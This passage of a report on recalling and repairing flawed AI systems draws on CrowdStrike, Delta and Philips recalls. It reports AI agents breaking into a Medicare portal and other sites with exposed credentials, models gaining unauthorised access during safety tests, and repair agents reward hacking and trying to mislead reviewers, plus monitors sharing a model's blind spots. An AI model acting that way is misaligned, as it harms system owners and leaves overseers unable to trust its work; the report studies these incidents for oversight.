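The rule is useful in a mass repair because it binds the deployer. An agency has to stop using a system that lacks the safeguards even if the developer denies that anything is wrong. Its drawback is that each agency decides for itself. If ten agencies use the same flawed model, some may stop using it while others grant themselves waivers, and the agencies with waivers may not be the ones whose users have no alternative. The budget office could reduce the problem by comparing all the waivers for products that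 share a component.

### Choosing a form of approval

A regulator could review each of the 40 products that use the retrained model, approve the repair for all of them at once, or rely on plans it had approved earlier.

| Form of approval | What it catches | What it misses | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Conflicts between the repair and one product's instructions, filters or users | Harm that continues while products wait, and patterns across products | Few products, serious consequences and large differences between them |
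| Group | Defects in the shared repair itself | Conflicts in products that differ from those tested | Many similar products and an urgent flaw |
| Advance | Poor results on tests chosen beforehand | Problems that nobody anticipated | Routine changes that the manufacturer can describe and measure |

With group approval, the reviewers could test the shared repair once, which would take four weeks, then spend one week on each product, again handling five at a time. They would finish after 12 weeks instead of 24, and the products would cause about 238 harms instead of 378. With advance approval, the providers could all run their agreed tests at the same time. If those took a week, about 28 harms would occur.

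The faster methods reduce harm only if they don't let through too many bad repairs. A short group review could easily miss a product whose rules conflict with the repair, as the letter program's divide-by-1,000 rule would. If each missed conflict causes one harm a day for 30 days before anyone notices, five of them cause 150 harms, slightly more than the 140 that group approval prevented.

Testing a random sample of products reliably finds conflicts only if they are fairly common. If 30 of 300 products have a conflict, a random sample of 20 has almost a 90% chance of including at least one. If only three do, the chance is below 20%. The regulator should test the most unusual products as well as a random sample, and ask every provider to declare any custom rules that depend on the old model's behaviour.

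Group approval works well when the affected systems are very similar. Europe's aviation regulator could require one correction for thousands of Airbus aircraft because the affected computers were nearly identical. Products built on a shared AI model often differ more. Two hospitals using the same version of the letter program would make a suitable group, but the letter program and a program that sorts job applications would not, even if both used the same model.

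US vehicle law avoids the delay by letting manufacturers install a repair before the regulator approves it, as Tesla did with its Autosteer update. For an AI flaw that is already injuring people, a regulator could allow a repair that passes a short set of tests and require a full review within, say, 90 days. The permission should expire automatically if the provider misses the deadline, and the provider should keep the old version or a manual fallback ready in case the review finds a problem.

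## Staffing a mass repair

Even when a regulator approves a repair quickly, people still have to install it, test it and answer questions about it. Much of that work falls on the few engineers who know the faulty component well.

### Work that competes for the same people

At least six kinds of work start at about the same time:

- Diagnosis: tracing the flaw to its source.
- Repair: correcting the shared component and adapting each product to it.
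- Testing: checking every repaired product.
- Customer support: telling customers what to switch off and helping those whose products stop working.
- Legal review: working out whom the company must notify, and checking notices and contracts.
- Other services: dealing with the ordinary faults that continue in every other product.

If the developer's engineers take the calls about the dosage error themselves, half an hour with each of the 300 hospitals comes to 150 hours, or five weeks of one engineer's time at 30 hours a week. Support staff with a script could handle most of those calls and pass only the unusual ones to the engineers. Lawyers also need the engineers' help, because a notice to hospitals has to describe the flaw correctly. The developer could appoint one engineer to answer everybody's questions so that the others can work without interruption.

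### Authority to act at night

Someone has to be able to suspend a model at 3 a.m. without first reaching the chief executive. The developer needs a duty engineer who may restrict the model or roll it back, a duty manager who may take staff off other work, and a duty lawyer who may approve a warning to customers. Each hospital needs someone who can tell doctors to go back to writing letters by hand, and all of these people need deputies.

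They will often have to decide without full evidence. Suppose the duty engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is causing 10 harms an hour, and that writing letters by hand instead would cause one harm every two hours. Leaving the model on would then cause an expected 2 harms an hour. If she waits seven hours for a 10 a.m. meeting, the expected total is 14 harms, compared with 3.5 if she suspends the model at once. She can act on weak evidence because staff can reverse a suspension in the morning. Deleting the model would need stronger evidence and more people's agreement. The company should also promise not to punish reasonable false alarms, or she may wait for proof.

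Developers' published safety frameworks, which describe how a company plans to manage catastrophic risks, seldom specify who makes major decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say or a veto. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero.

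A company with a low score may still be prepared, since it may keep its duty rosters and incident plans private. But hospitals and regulators can't rely on a plan they have never seen. Companies could also publish much more than they do. A framework that combined the best practices already found among the 12 would score 75% on governance, while the median score is 20%.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

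CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers and receives frequent updates about new kinds of attack. Just after midnight New York time on 19 July 2024, the company sent an update with 21 input fields to software that expected 20. The software tried to read data that was not there, and Windows crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

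CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, which protected every machine that connected later. But many of the machines that already had the file kept crashing at startup before they could download the correction. A technician had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file. PYMNTS's *Trending* mentions millions of hours of manual labour. That is plausible, because repairing 8.5 million machines at 15 minutes each would take about 2.1 million hours.

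Adam Meyers told Congress that CrowdStrike sent its own staff to customers and brought in partner companies (*Testimony of Adam Meyers*, 2024). TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reports that Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers. Customers' own IT departments must have done most of the work, since a few hundred engineers cannot visit millions of machines.

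CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) gives the dates of the recovery:

| Time since the faulty update | Progress |
|---|---|
| 78 minutes | CrowdStrike withdraws the file |
| 3 days | CrowdStrike introduces automated repair |
| Almost 6 days | More than 97% of Windows machines with the software are online |
| Almost 11 days | About 99% are online |

These percentages compare the number of Windows machines online and running the software with the number before the update, so they include machines that never crashed. If a third of the machines had crashed, for example, 97% online would mean about 9% of the crashed machines were still down. The last of the reported percentages is close to a full recovery, because the number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

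Independent data on hospitals show a similar pattern, with many services recovering quickly and a few taking much longer. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* used internet scans to check 2,232 US hospitals and found disrupted services at 759 of them. About 58% of the services recovered within 6 hours, but about 8% were down for more than 48 hours. Scans from outside would probably miss a nurse's computer on a ward, which technicians may have taken longer to reach than a central server.

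### Delta's slow recovery

Delta Air Lines was one of the worst-affected companies. Its chief executive said its IT team reset 40,000 servers by hand, according to CIO Dive. Delta's *Delta people working 24/7 to restore operation, support customers* explains that after repairing the machines, staff had to wait for the applications on them to synchronise. The system that assigns crews to flights took longest to synchronise. Delta had enough pilots and cabin crew but could not get them to the right aircraft.

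On Monday 22 July, Delta cancelled 1,160 flights, almost 30% of its schedule, while United, JetBlue and American together cancelled fewer than 200 (Fortune, 2024). Delta returned to normal on Thursday, after cancelling more than 7,000 flights. *Delta expects $380 million in lost sales from the CrowdStrike outage* (Schlangenstein, 2024) reports that the company also expected $170 million in costs for passengers' expenses and crews.

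The companies disagree about whether Delta refused help. According to Carrier Management, Microsoft said that its employees offered Delta free support every day from 19 to 23 July and that Delta always declined. Delta's lawyer said that CrowdStrike only referred the airline to a public website for the first 65 hours, and that CrowdStrike's automated repair later introduced a second bug. CrowdStrike replied that its security chief had been in direct contact with Delta's.

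Microsoft suggested that Delta refused its help because the crew system ran on technology from other suppliers, such as IBM (CRN's *Microsoft: Delta Likely Refused Help Because Of Outdated IT Systems* quotes the letter). Microsoft had a reason to blame Delta because it was facing a possible lawsuit. But if Microsoft was right, its engineers could have done little to help with the system that was delaying the recovery most.

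CrowdStrike's lawyers said its contract with Delta limited any liability to less than $10 million. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta to try to prove gross negligence, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). If such limits hold, a supplier has little financial reason to keep enough staff on call for a failure that may cost a single customer over $500 million.

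### How many engineers a repair needs

Suppose 400 systems have the same flaw and each takes 12 hours to repair and test, for a total of 4,800 hours. The developer has 30 engineers, who can each spend 30 hours a week on the repairs and the rest of their time on other services. Together they provide 900 hours a week, so the work takes 5.3 weeks.

Many of the systems may be nearly identical. If 320 of them fall into 10 families, and one 40-hour repair works for a whole family, repairing the families takes 400 hours. The other 80 systems, at 12 hours each, take 960 hours, for a total of 1,360 hours, or 1.5 weeks. On these figures, a shared repair saves time for any family of four or more systems.

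Suppose the engineers have grouped one family of 32 systems wrongly, perhaps because its members share a model but use different drug databases. The shared repair fails, and repairing all 32 systems individually adds 384 hours. The total rises to 1,744 hours, or 1.9 weeks, which is still much faster than repairing all 400 systems separately.

The mistake is more dangerous if nobody notices it. The developer's records would list 32 systems as repaired while they kept giving wrong doses. If each caused one harm every ten days, they would cause 96 harms in a month. Testing each of the 320 grouped systems for an hour would add 320 hours, and the whole job would take 2.3 weeks even with the wrongly grouped family. The developer should almost certainly run those tests.

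This calculation assumes that any engineer can do any task. Suppose instead that 3 of the 12 hours are safety testing and only four of the 30 engineers can do it. Without grouping, those four have 1,200 hours of testing and can do 120 hours a week, so the job takes 10 weeks however fast the others work. If four of the other engineers learn to test, the job takes about 5.5 weeks. Before borrowing more staff, a manager should find out which task has the longest queue.

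### Staff transfers at AI companies

In the month before it released Claude Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards by transferring people from other teams. On 30 June 2026, while the model was still suspended, Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It did not say whether that team could restrict a model on its own authority.

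Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a larger transfer that began in early April, after its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers also left model training for a time. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Such criteria are a good idea because managers will otherwise want their engineers back as soon as the crisis seems less urgent.

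The effort largely missed safety tests run by outside companies. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during such tests. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, the first incident happened in April and Anthropic did not detect it for about three months. Adding engineers is unlikely to uncover problems in areas that nobody has asked them to check.

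Anthropic carried out something close to a mass repair at the same time. It trains models partly in environments, which are sets of practice tasks with automatic scoring, and some of these rewarded cheating. Its automated checks were flagging environments faster than people could judge them. In April the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month while the environments' owners tested and fixed them. It flagged more than 10% of these environments and required every repaired one to pass a new review. Reviewers still sometimes dismissed real problems as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

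### Repairs by AI agents

AI agents may be able to do some of this work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak with little human involvement. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tests a similar idea on ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and concealing uncertainty.

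The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and repaired small models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, one failure at a time:

1. Four agents surveyed published methods.
2. Five others worked in parallel. Each chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor read the code. It rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
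5. A separate program scored the model and shared the result with the other agents, which then tried again, for up to 48 hours.

Each repair was scored on how much of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect one it closed on each benchmark. For example, a repair that raised a result from 0.6 to 0.9 closed 75% of the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these scores across three to five benchmarks, so the overall score was zero if any benchmark failed to improve. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

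The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The researchers also paid 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety to propose repairs for seven of the failures, giving each person up to eight hours. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. A person cost $150 an hour and an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of the computers used for training.

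The comparison favours the agents because each person submitted an idea without seeing how well it worked, while the agents tried about 150 methods and kept the best. Some of the best method's lead may also have been luck. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, averaged over the final results of several runs, and that the people closed 20%, averaged over all the proposals from six people. But the agents' best method for deception was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues accept that this was not a direct contest and suggest that people refine the methods the agents find.

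This approach would suit the dosage error, because the developer can produce thousands of letters with known doses. The developer would need to add tests of medical summaries, which the study's three capability checks do not cover. Such agents also do only part of the job, and they save less time than grouping the systems does. If they took over 5 of the 12 hours for each system, 400 systems would still need 2,800 hours of human work, or 3.1 weeks.

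### When the repair tool has the same flaw

A repair agent may run on the model it is supposed to repair, or on a closely related model. If such an agent writes the test letters for the dosage error and reads micrograms as milligrams in the answer key, the repaired model could get full marks for wrong doses.

Automated checking has the same weakness. If 10 in every 1,000 letters still have a wrong dose, a checker that catches 90% of the errors leaves one wrong letter, while a checker that tends to make the same mistake and catches only 10% leaves nine.

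In the study by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and confirmed suspected cases of cheating. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Others imitated the benchmark in their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. The agents often described these plans openly in their reasoning, which made them easier to catch, but a monitor running on the same model could overlook tricks that the agent doesn't recognise as cheating. The researchers kept the unseen test data out of the agents' reach, which protects the results better than a second check by the same model.

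*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues) argues that automated research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even if the agents are not trying to sabotage it. The paper focuses mainly on tasks that people find hard to judge. A wrong dose is much easier to recognise because people can check it against the patient's record. For flaws such as deception, a developer should be slower to accept an agent's own report that a repair has worked.

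The safest checker for the dosage error is probably an ordinary program that compares each dose with the record, plus a pharmacist who reads a random sample. For flaws that take more judgement to check, the developer could use another company's model or an older one that lacks the flaw. Chen and colleagues had the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 repair an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This result is promising, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same automated audit that produced those scores.

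The tool may also be unavailable, as Fable 5 was for part of June. OpenAI's September pause would have stopped any repair agents running on its most capable models. Delta had a similar problem in 2024, when many of its backup systems also depended on Windows and CrowdStrike.

### Drills and borrowed staff

A drill can reveal such dependencies before an emergency. Experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked incident-response frameworks and playbooks third among the most cost-effective ways to improve AI security. But an untested playbook may contain phone numbers and steps that no longer work.

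For the dosage error, the developer could start an unannounced drill at 3 a.m. with the duty manager unreachable and the usual AI tools switched off. The developer would record how long staff took to suspend a test copy of the model and to reach someone at each of a few hospitals. Engineers could then repair copies of ten systems and time the work. If each took 18 hours instead of 12, repairing all 400 separately would take 8 weeks, and the developer would know in advance that it needed more people.

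Some of those people could come from other organisations. Electricity companies in the United States have long lent each other repair crews after storms under agreements they make beforehand. An agreement between software companies or hospitals should settle who pays the borrowed staff, who directs them and who is liable for their mistakes. It should also cover security checks and confidentiality, because a visiting engineer may see patients' records. The borrowed staff also need the right skills, and a joint drill is a good way to test them.

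A shared flaw makes it harder to borrow technicians, because it can affect lender and borrower at the same time. Hospitals that use the same letter program, for example, will all need their own technicians in the same week. Each hospital should therefore have an agreement with at least one partner that uses a different model.

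## Reaching those affected and measuring completion

A hospital has to know about a repair before it can install it. Some flaws also create work for people who don't operate the system. After the dosage error, pharmacists have to recheck old letters, and doctors have to call patients who may be taking the wrong dose.

### Where a notice stops

The developer can email its direct customers within an hour, but each organisation after that has to pass the message on. The cloud company's only contact for the software firm may be a billing address that an accountant reads. The firm's contact at a hospital may be a manager who signed the contract three years ago and has since left. If the hospital bought the program through a reseller, the reseller has the contact and may not want to share its customer list. Twenty doctors at the hospital may share one account, so the firm can't tell from its records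 which of them have seen the warning.

Patients are even harder to reach, because they have no account with any of these companies and probably don't know that a model drafted their letter. The same is true of job applicants whom a program rejected. Only the employer has their addresses, and it has little reason to write to them.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 customers with 100 users each. It has a working contact for 95% of the customers (950), and 80% of those (760) act on the notice. If they each reach 60% of their users, 45,600 of the 100,000 users are reached, or about 46%.

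The percentages multiply, so the developer gains most by improving the lowest one. Finding the 50 missing contacts would raise the total only to 48%, while getting customers to reach 90% of their users instead of 60% would raise it to about 68%, so a message that customers can forward unchanged would probably help more than a complete address list.

The calculation also assumes all customers are the same size. If one customer has half the users and ignores the notice, the total falls to about 23%. If that customer acts and reaches 60% of its users, the total is about 53%. The developer should phone its largest customers on the first day, along with any whose users face unusually high risk.

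A developer that hosts its model can skip some of these steps by returning a warning with every answer, but the letter program's users will see the warning only if the program displays it.

### OpenAI's email to the Australian government

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching government spending on medicines for skin conditions and had failed to get the figures by the normal route, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

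News that an OpenAI agent had got into a Medicare portal took three months to reach the prime minister's office. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of the delay from documents tabled in parliament, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) adds some dates from the Guardian's reporting.

| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
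| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the break-in by this date |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Agency staff find the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cyber defence |
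| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator have been told |
| 22 September | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details |

OpenAI had sent the email to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. TechRadar considers this route reasonable for a member of the public but odd for a company reporting what its own model did. The email first described a "security vulnerability", as an outside researcher's report might, then explained that OpenAI's own model had used it to read internal files.

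OpenAI and the Australian government were both slow to pass on news of the break-in. OpenAI waited 29 days after recording it to tell the government, which then took nine days to inform its most senior people. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company's delay, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted investigators to find out why government systems had missed the intrusion.

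OpenAI apologised on 29 September. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) lists three other public bodies whose systems its models had accessed: the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the Victorian health department and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. The company later added a fifth case, involving fire records at the New South Wales parks service. According to The Korea Times, OpenAI promised the affected agencies expert help and credits towards cyber defence.

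At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had waited to understand more of the facts, but he now thought it "better to inform even with partial information" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). He also agreed that the agency might never have discovered the break-in without the email. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

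Kwon said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that Anthropic would have reported such a breach "within a matter of days or sooner". Prompt notice depends on the company detecting the incident, and Anthropic had been slow to detect its own models' break-ins during safety tests. Both companies said they would welcome mandatory reporting, which could at least set a deadline and specify where to send reports.

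OpenAI's reason for waiting has some merit, because first accounts are often wrong and an agency may waste days searching the wrong server. US vehicle law deals with this by requiring two notices when a repair isn't ready. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) explains that a manufacturer must send owners an interim notice within 60 days of reporting the defect to the regulator, then a second notice when the repair becomes available. Sixty days is far too long for a dosage error, but the same approach would work with the first notice sent within hours and the second within days.

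### What a notice has to contain

The first notice about the dosage error should give hospitals and clinics:

- the product, the affected versions and the dates when they were in use
- what goes wrong, with an example
- what to do today, and what to use in place of the program
- who should not stop using it without advice, and whom they should ask
- what the developer doesn't know yet, and when it will write again
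- who else needs the message, with a version ready to forward
- a phone number that someone answers at night, and a request to confirm receipt

A notice should put the most important facts first. It could begin, "Discharge letters written since 3 March may list doses a thousand times too high. Check every dose against the patient's record before sending a letter." A notice about "an issue affecting unit handling in some outputs" would be just as accurate, but a busy pharmacist might put off dealing with it.

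The sender should treat a notice as undelivered until someone with authority to switch off the system confirms receiving it. If nobody confirms by a set deadline, the sender should phone. For the dosage error, that deadline should be a few hours. Services Australia asked OpenAI no questions for 12 days after the email arrived.

### How many people act on a recall

Carmakers have better contact records than most AI developers because US states register vehicles and their owners. Even so, about a third of recalled vehicles go unrepaired for more than a year. NHTSA found that, by the fifth quarterly report, major manufacturers had repaired 62.1% of the light vehicles they recalled from 2018 to 2022. The figure was 60% for 2014 to 2018 in an earlier NHTSA report. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, cites 69% for passenger vehicles recalled in 2018.

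NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) gives average completion rates for all types of vehicle, ranging from 61.5% for recalls issued in 2021 to 73.4% for those issued in 2024. The latest figure may be too high because it includes only recalls that have five quarters of data or reached 100% sooner, so it could leave out a slow recall from late 2024 but count a quick one.

The overall completion rate also depends on how recalls are averaged. NHTSA gives the example of two Fiat Chrysler recalls, one of about 700 vehicles with 100% repaired and one of about 3,000 with 86% repaired. The average is 89% if every vehicle counts equally and 93% if both recalls count equally. A developer that repaired many tiny products but neglected a large one could make its record look much better by using the second method.

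Rates are lower for tyres, child seats and other equipment, mainly because manufacturers have less accurate information about who owns them. They are lower still for ordinary consumer goods. In 2017 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission said that about 6% of recalled products that had reached consumers were corrected. Its staff said the share was around half when companies could contact buyers directly. Direct contact probably explains much of the difference, but not all of it, because companies tend to have addresses for buyers of expensive goods, who have more reason to respond.

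NHTSA's statistical analysis identified three factors that affect vehicle repairs: the manufacturer, the age of the oldest vehicle in the recall, and the delay before a remedy is available. An owner who calls a dealer and learns that there are no parts may not call again. Remedies tended to take longer for large recalls. From 2021 to 2025, 79% of vehicle recalls had a remedy within two months, but those recalls covered only 53% of the recalled vehicles.

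An easy remedy helps too. Tesla's Autosteer update reached nearly all the recalled cars because owners didn't have to visit a dealer. There is less evidence about wording and reminders. Congress asked NHTSA to study how notices could reach more owners, be easier to understand and encourage repairs. The independent monitor of the Takata airbag recalls recommended frequent reminders through several channels and blunt language about the danger. That advice is sensible, but it came from experience with the recalls, not from a controlled trial of each change.

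An AI developer can act on most of this before anything goes wrong. It can require customers to keep a technical contact up to date. It can also send them a test message twice a year to find out who replies. When it has to warn people before a repair is ready, the notice should include something they can do at once, such as checking doses by hand, or they may ignore the next notice.

### The Philips Respironics breathing machines

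In June 2021 Philips Respironics recalled ventilators and machines for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Foam that muffled the machines' noise could break down, and patients could inhale the particles or the gases it gave off. The recall eventually covered more than five million machines worldwide.

Philips had sold many of the recalled machines through medical equipment suppliers, which had the patients' names and addresses. The company asked the suppliers to pass on its notice and asked patients to register their machines on a website. A patient could easily miss both, for example after moving house or changing supplier. In March 2022, nine months into the recall, the FDA concluded that these efforts were inadequate and ordered Philips to notify patients within 45 days. The agency thought a significant share of users were probably still unaware of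 the risk. Many patients who did register waited more than a year for a replacement.

Patients also had to decide whether to keep using a machine that might be harming them. Someone who depends on a ventilator can die without it. Untreated sleep apnoea strains the heart and makes people more likely to fall asleep while driving. Philips initially told most US users of sleep machines to stop using them, but told people on life-sustaining ventilators not to stop until they had spoken to their doctors. The doctors then had to weigh an uncertain risk from the foam against the well-known risk of going without treatment.

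The charity's rural clinics could face a similar choice. If the laptop is a nurse's only source of dosing information, an instruction to switch it off may lead to more mistakes. The notice should come with a printed dosing chart or a pharmacist's phone number, and the charity should check that each clinic has one or the other before removing the program.

### Checking that repairs have happened

To estimate how many systems are safe, the developer needs evidence from the systems themselves, because the number of messages sent is a poor measure. Each kind of evidence has gaps.

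| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | The developer had an address | Dead mailboxes and unread messages |
| A customer's confirmation | Someone at the customer believes the repair is done | Other copies in the same organisation |
| Server logs with no requests to the old version | Nobody is using that version on those servers | Copies on other companies' servers or on laptops |
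| Version reports from devices | Which model each connected device has | Devices that are switched off, and faults in the repair |
| Tests on a random sample | How often repaired systems still fail | Rare faults, and systems missing from the list |

Suppose 290 of the 300 hospitals confirm that they have installed the dosage repair. The software firm picks 60 of the 290 at random and has each run a set of test letters. Six still have the error, perhaps because one department kept an old copy. The estimated failure rate is 10%, though with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 20%. The best estimate is therefore that 261 hospitals, or 87% of the total, are safe, compared with the 97% that confirmed the repair.

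Under the FDA's recall rules for such checks, a company may have to contact every business that received the product, 10% of them, 2% or none, depending on the danger. For the dosage error, the firm should check every hospital whose letters go out without a pharmacist's review, but could sample the others.

The developer also has to decide which systems to leave out of the total. NHTSA calculates a recall's completion rate by dividing the number of vehicles repaired, or inspected and found not to need repair, by the number recalled minus those exported, stolen, scrapped or unavailable for other legitimate reasons. Manufacturers' reports also count the owners they could not reach. If an AI developer subtracted systems whose operators it could not reach, poor contact records would raise its completion rate. For example, if 600 of 1,000 affected systems were repaired and the operators of another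 200 could not be found, the rate would be 75% instead of 60%. The developer should count a missing operator's system as unrepaired unless it has evidence that the system is off.

NHTSA acknowledges that it cannot verify manufacturers' figures for repairs or exclusions. In April 2023 the FDA challenged Philips's published figures, saying that considerably fewer replacement machines had reached patients than the company's count of machines and repair kits suggested. A regulator overseeing an AI recall could ask for more than the company's own figures, such as server logs and the results of sample tests.

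### Closing and reopening a recall

US rules offer two models for ending a recall. Vehicle manufacturers have to report their progress for eight quarters and then once a year for three years, so the required reporting can stop while many cars remain unrepaired. The FDA ends a recall when the company has made all reasonable efforts and it is reasonable to assume that the product has been removed or corrected, to a degree that matches the hazard. The FDA's approach suits AI better because a date doesn't measure how much harm is continuing, but it needs numerical criteria for what counts as "reasonable".

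A high completion rate is not enough by itself. Suppose the hospitals cause two harms a day and the charity's ten laptops cause one. If all 300 hospitals have the repair and none of the laptops do, completion is 97%, but a third of the harm continues. The developer should close the recall only when:

- sample tests, and not just customers' reports, put completion above a target it set at the start
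- it has accounted individually for every known system whose users face a high risk
- it has shut down the old version wherever it can, and has warned the known operators of other copies
- nobody has confirmed a new case for long enough to mean something
- a named person remains responsible for late reports and for systems that nobody has found

How long a quiet period must last to suggest that the repair worked depends on how often people noticed the error before. If pharmacists were catching three wrong doses a week, two weeks without one would be very unlikely unless the repair had worked. If they were catching one every two months, there would be almost an 80% chance of two quiet weeks even without a repair. In that case, running test letters would show whether the repair worked sooner than waiting would.

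The developer should reopen the recall if repaired systems still fail, if the repair causes a new danger, or if someone finds an affected product that was never on the list. An old version can also return after a repair, for example when a hospital restores a server from last year's backup. Philips had to recall some machines twice. In late 2022 it found that the new foam in some repaired ventilators could come loose and block the flow of air. A few months later it recalled more than 1,000 repaired sleep machines because their serial numbers were wrong or duplicated, so patients could have received the wrong treatment settings. The developer should therefore keep its list of repaired systems and contacts after it closes a recall.

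## Reviewing harm already done

Once the developer has repaired the dosage error, the model writes correct letters, but the old letters are still in patients' records, and some patients may still be taking the wrong doses. Similarly, correcting a program that sorts job applications doesn't reopen the applications it already rejected, and switching off an agent doesn't change the passwords it copied.

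### What a review has to establish

For each past decision or action, reviewers need to find out what the system did, whom it affected and what would put it right. If the system wrote a discharge letter, for example, they would compare the dose in the letter with the one in the patient's record. If the doses differ, they would ask whether a pharmacist caught the error and, if not, whether the patient took the drug. Some patients will need only a corrected letter, while others will need a blood test, treatment or compensation. If a family doctor copied the wrong dose into a repeat prescription, someone has to correct that too.

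Reviewers can find most of what they need to know about an agent's actions in its logs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what information developers and deployers should keep and give to investigators on request. It identifies activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools as useful. The logs need to include what the agent received as well as what it requested, or reviewers won't know whose data it accessed.

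Routine log deletion can make a review impossible. If the letter program deletes its logs after 90 days and the flaw lasted six months, the logs for about half the letters are gone. The software firm should stop deleting logs on the day it learns of the flaw. In August 2026 a group of state Attorneys General (2026) asked OpenAI to preserve everything relevant to its agents' attack on Hugging Face, because they were examining whether the company had broken consumer-protection and privacy laws.

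### OpenAI's search through its agents' records

That attack led OpenAI to review what its agents had done elsewhere, and the number of known cases grew. In late July the company disclosed that an agent had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). In September Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had traced agents to more websites. Agents had made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving links to help each other with tasks. They had also written one user's access key into a log that anyone could read on a Vanderbilt University site.

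By early October OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data, which would take a person 66 million years to read, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*. OpenAI is using AI to search the records, working backward month by month. It is looking for websites that its agents entered or changed without permission, and for cases where the agents used passwords, programming interfaces or sensitive credentials.

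OpenAI's review costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Kitson (2026), in *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*. At that rate, six months would cost about $90 million. OpenAI expects the work to take months, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*, and does not appear to have published final results. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the review had been slower than he wanted. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* quotes his explanation that the company had to make sense of the logs and work with the affected organisations.

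A computer can search for suspicious activity, but someone still has to assess each case, because similar activity can be trivial or serious. Three cases involving US government agencies show the range. AI agents took data from the Census Bureau's website with login details they had found online. They tried to hack the Education Department's site and failed. They also posted data from the Securities and Exchange Commission on an online forum, but that data was already public. In *What Also Happened*, a commentary on the disclosures, thezvi reasonably dismisses the forum post and takes the Census Bureau case more seriously.

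The same commentary quotes OpenAI as saying that it began with cases in which its models might have bypassed security controls or made a service unavailable, or in which their misbehaviour had harmed someone else's site. The company also notifies organisations when an agent's activity exposes a possible weakness, even if the information involved may have been meant for the public, so a notice doesn't prove that an agent broke in.

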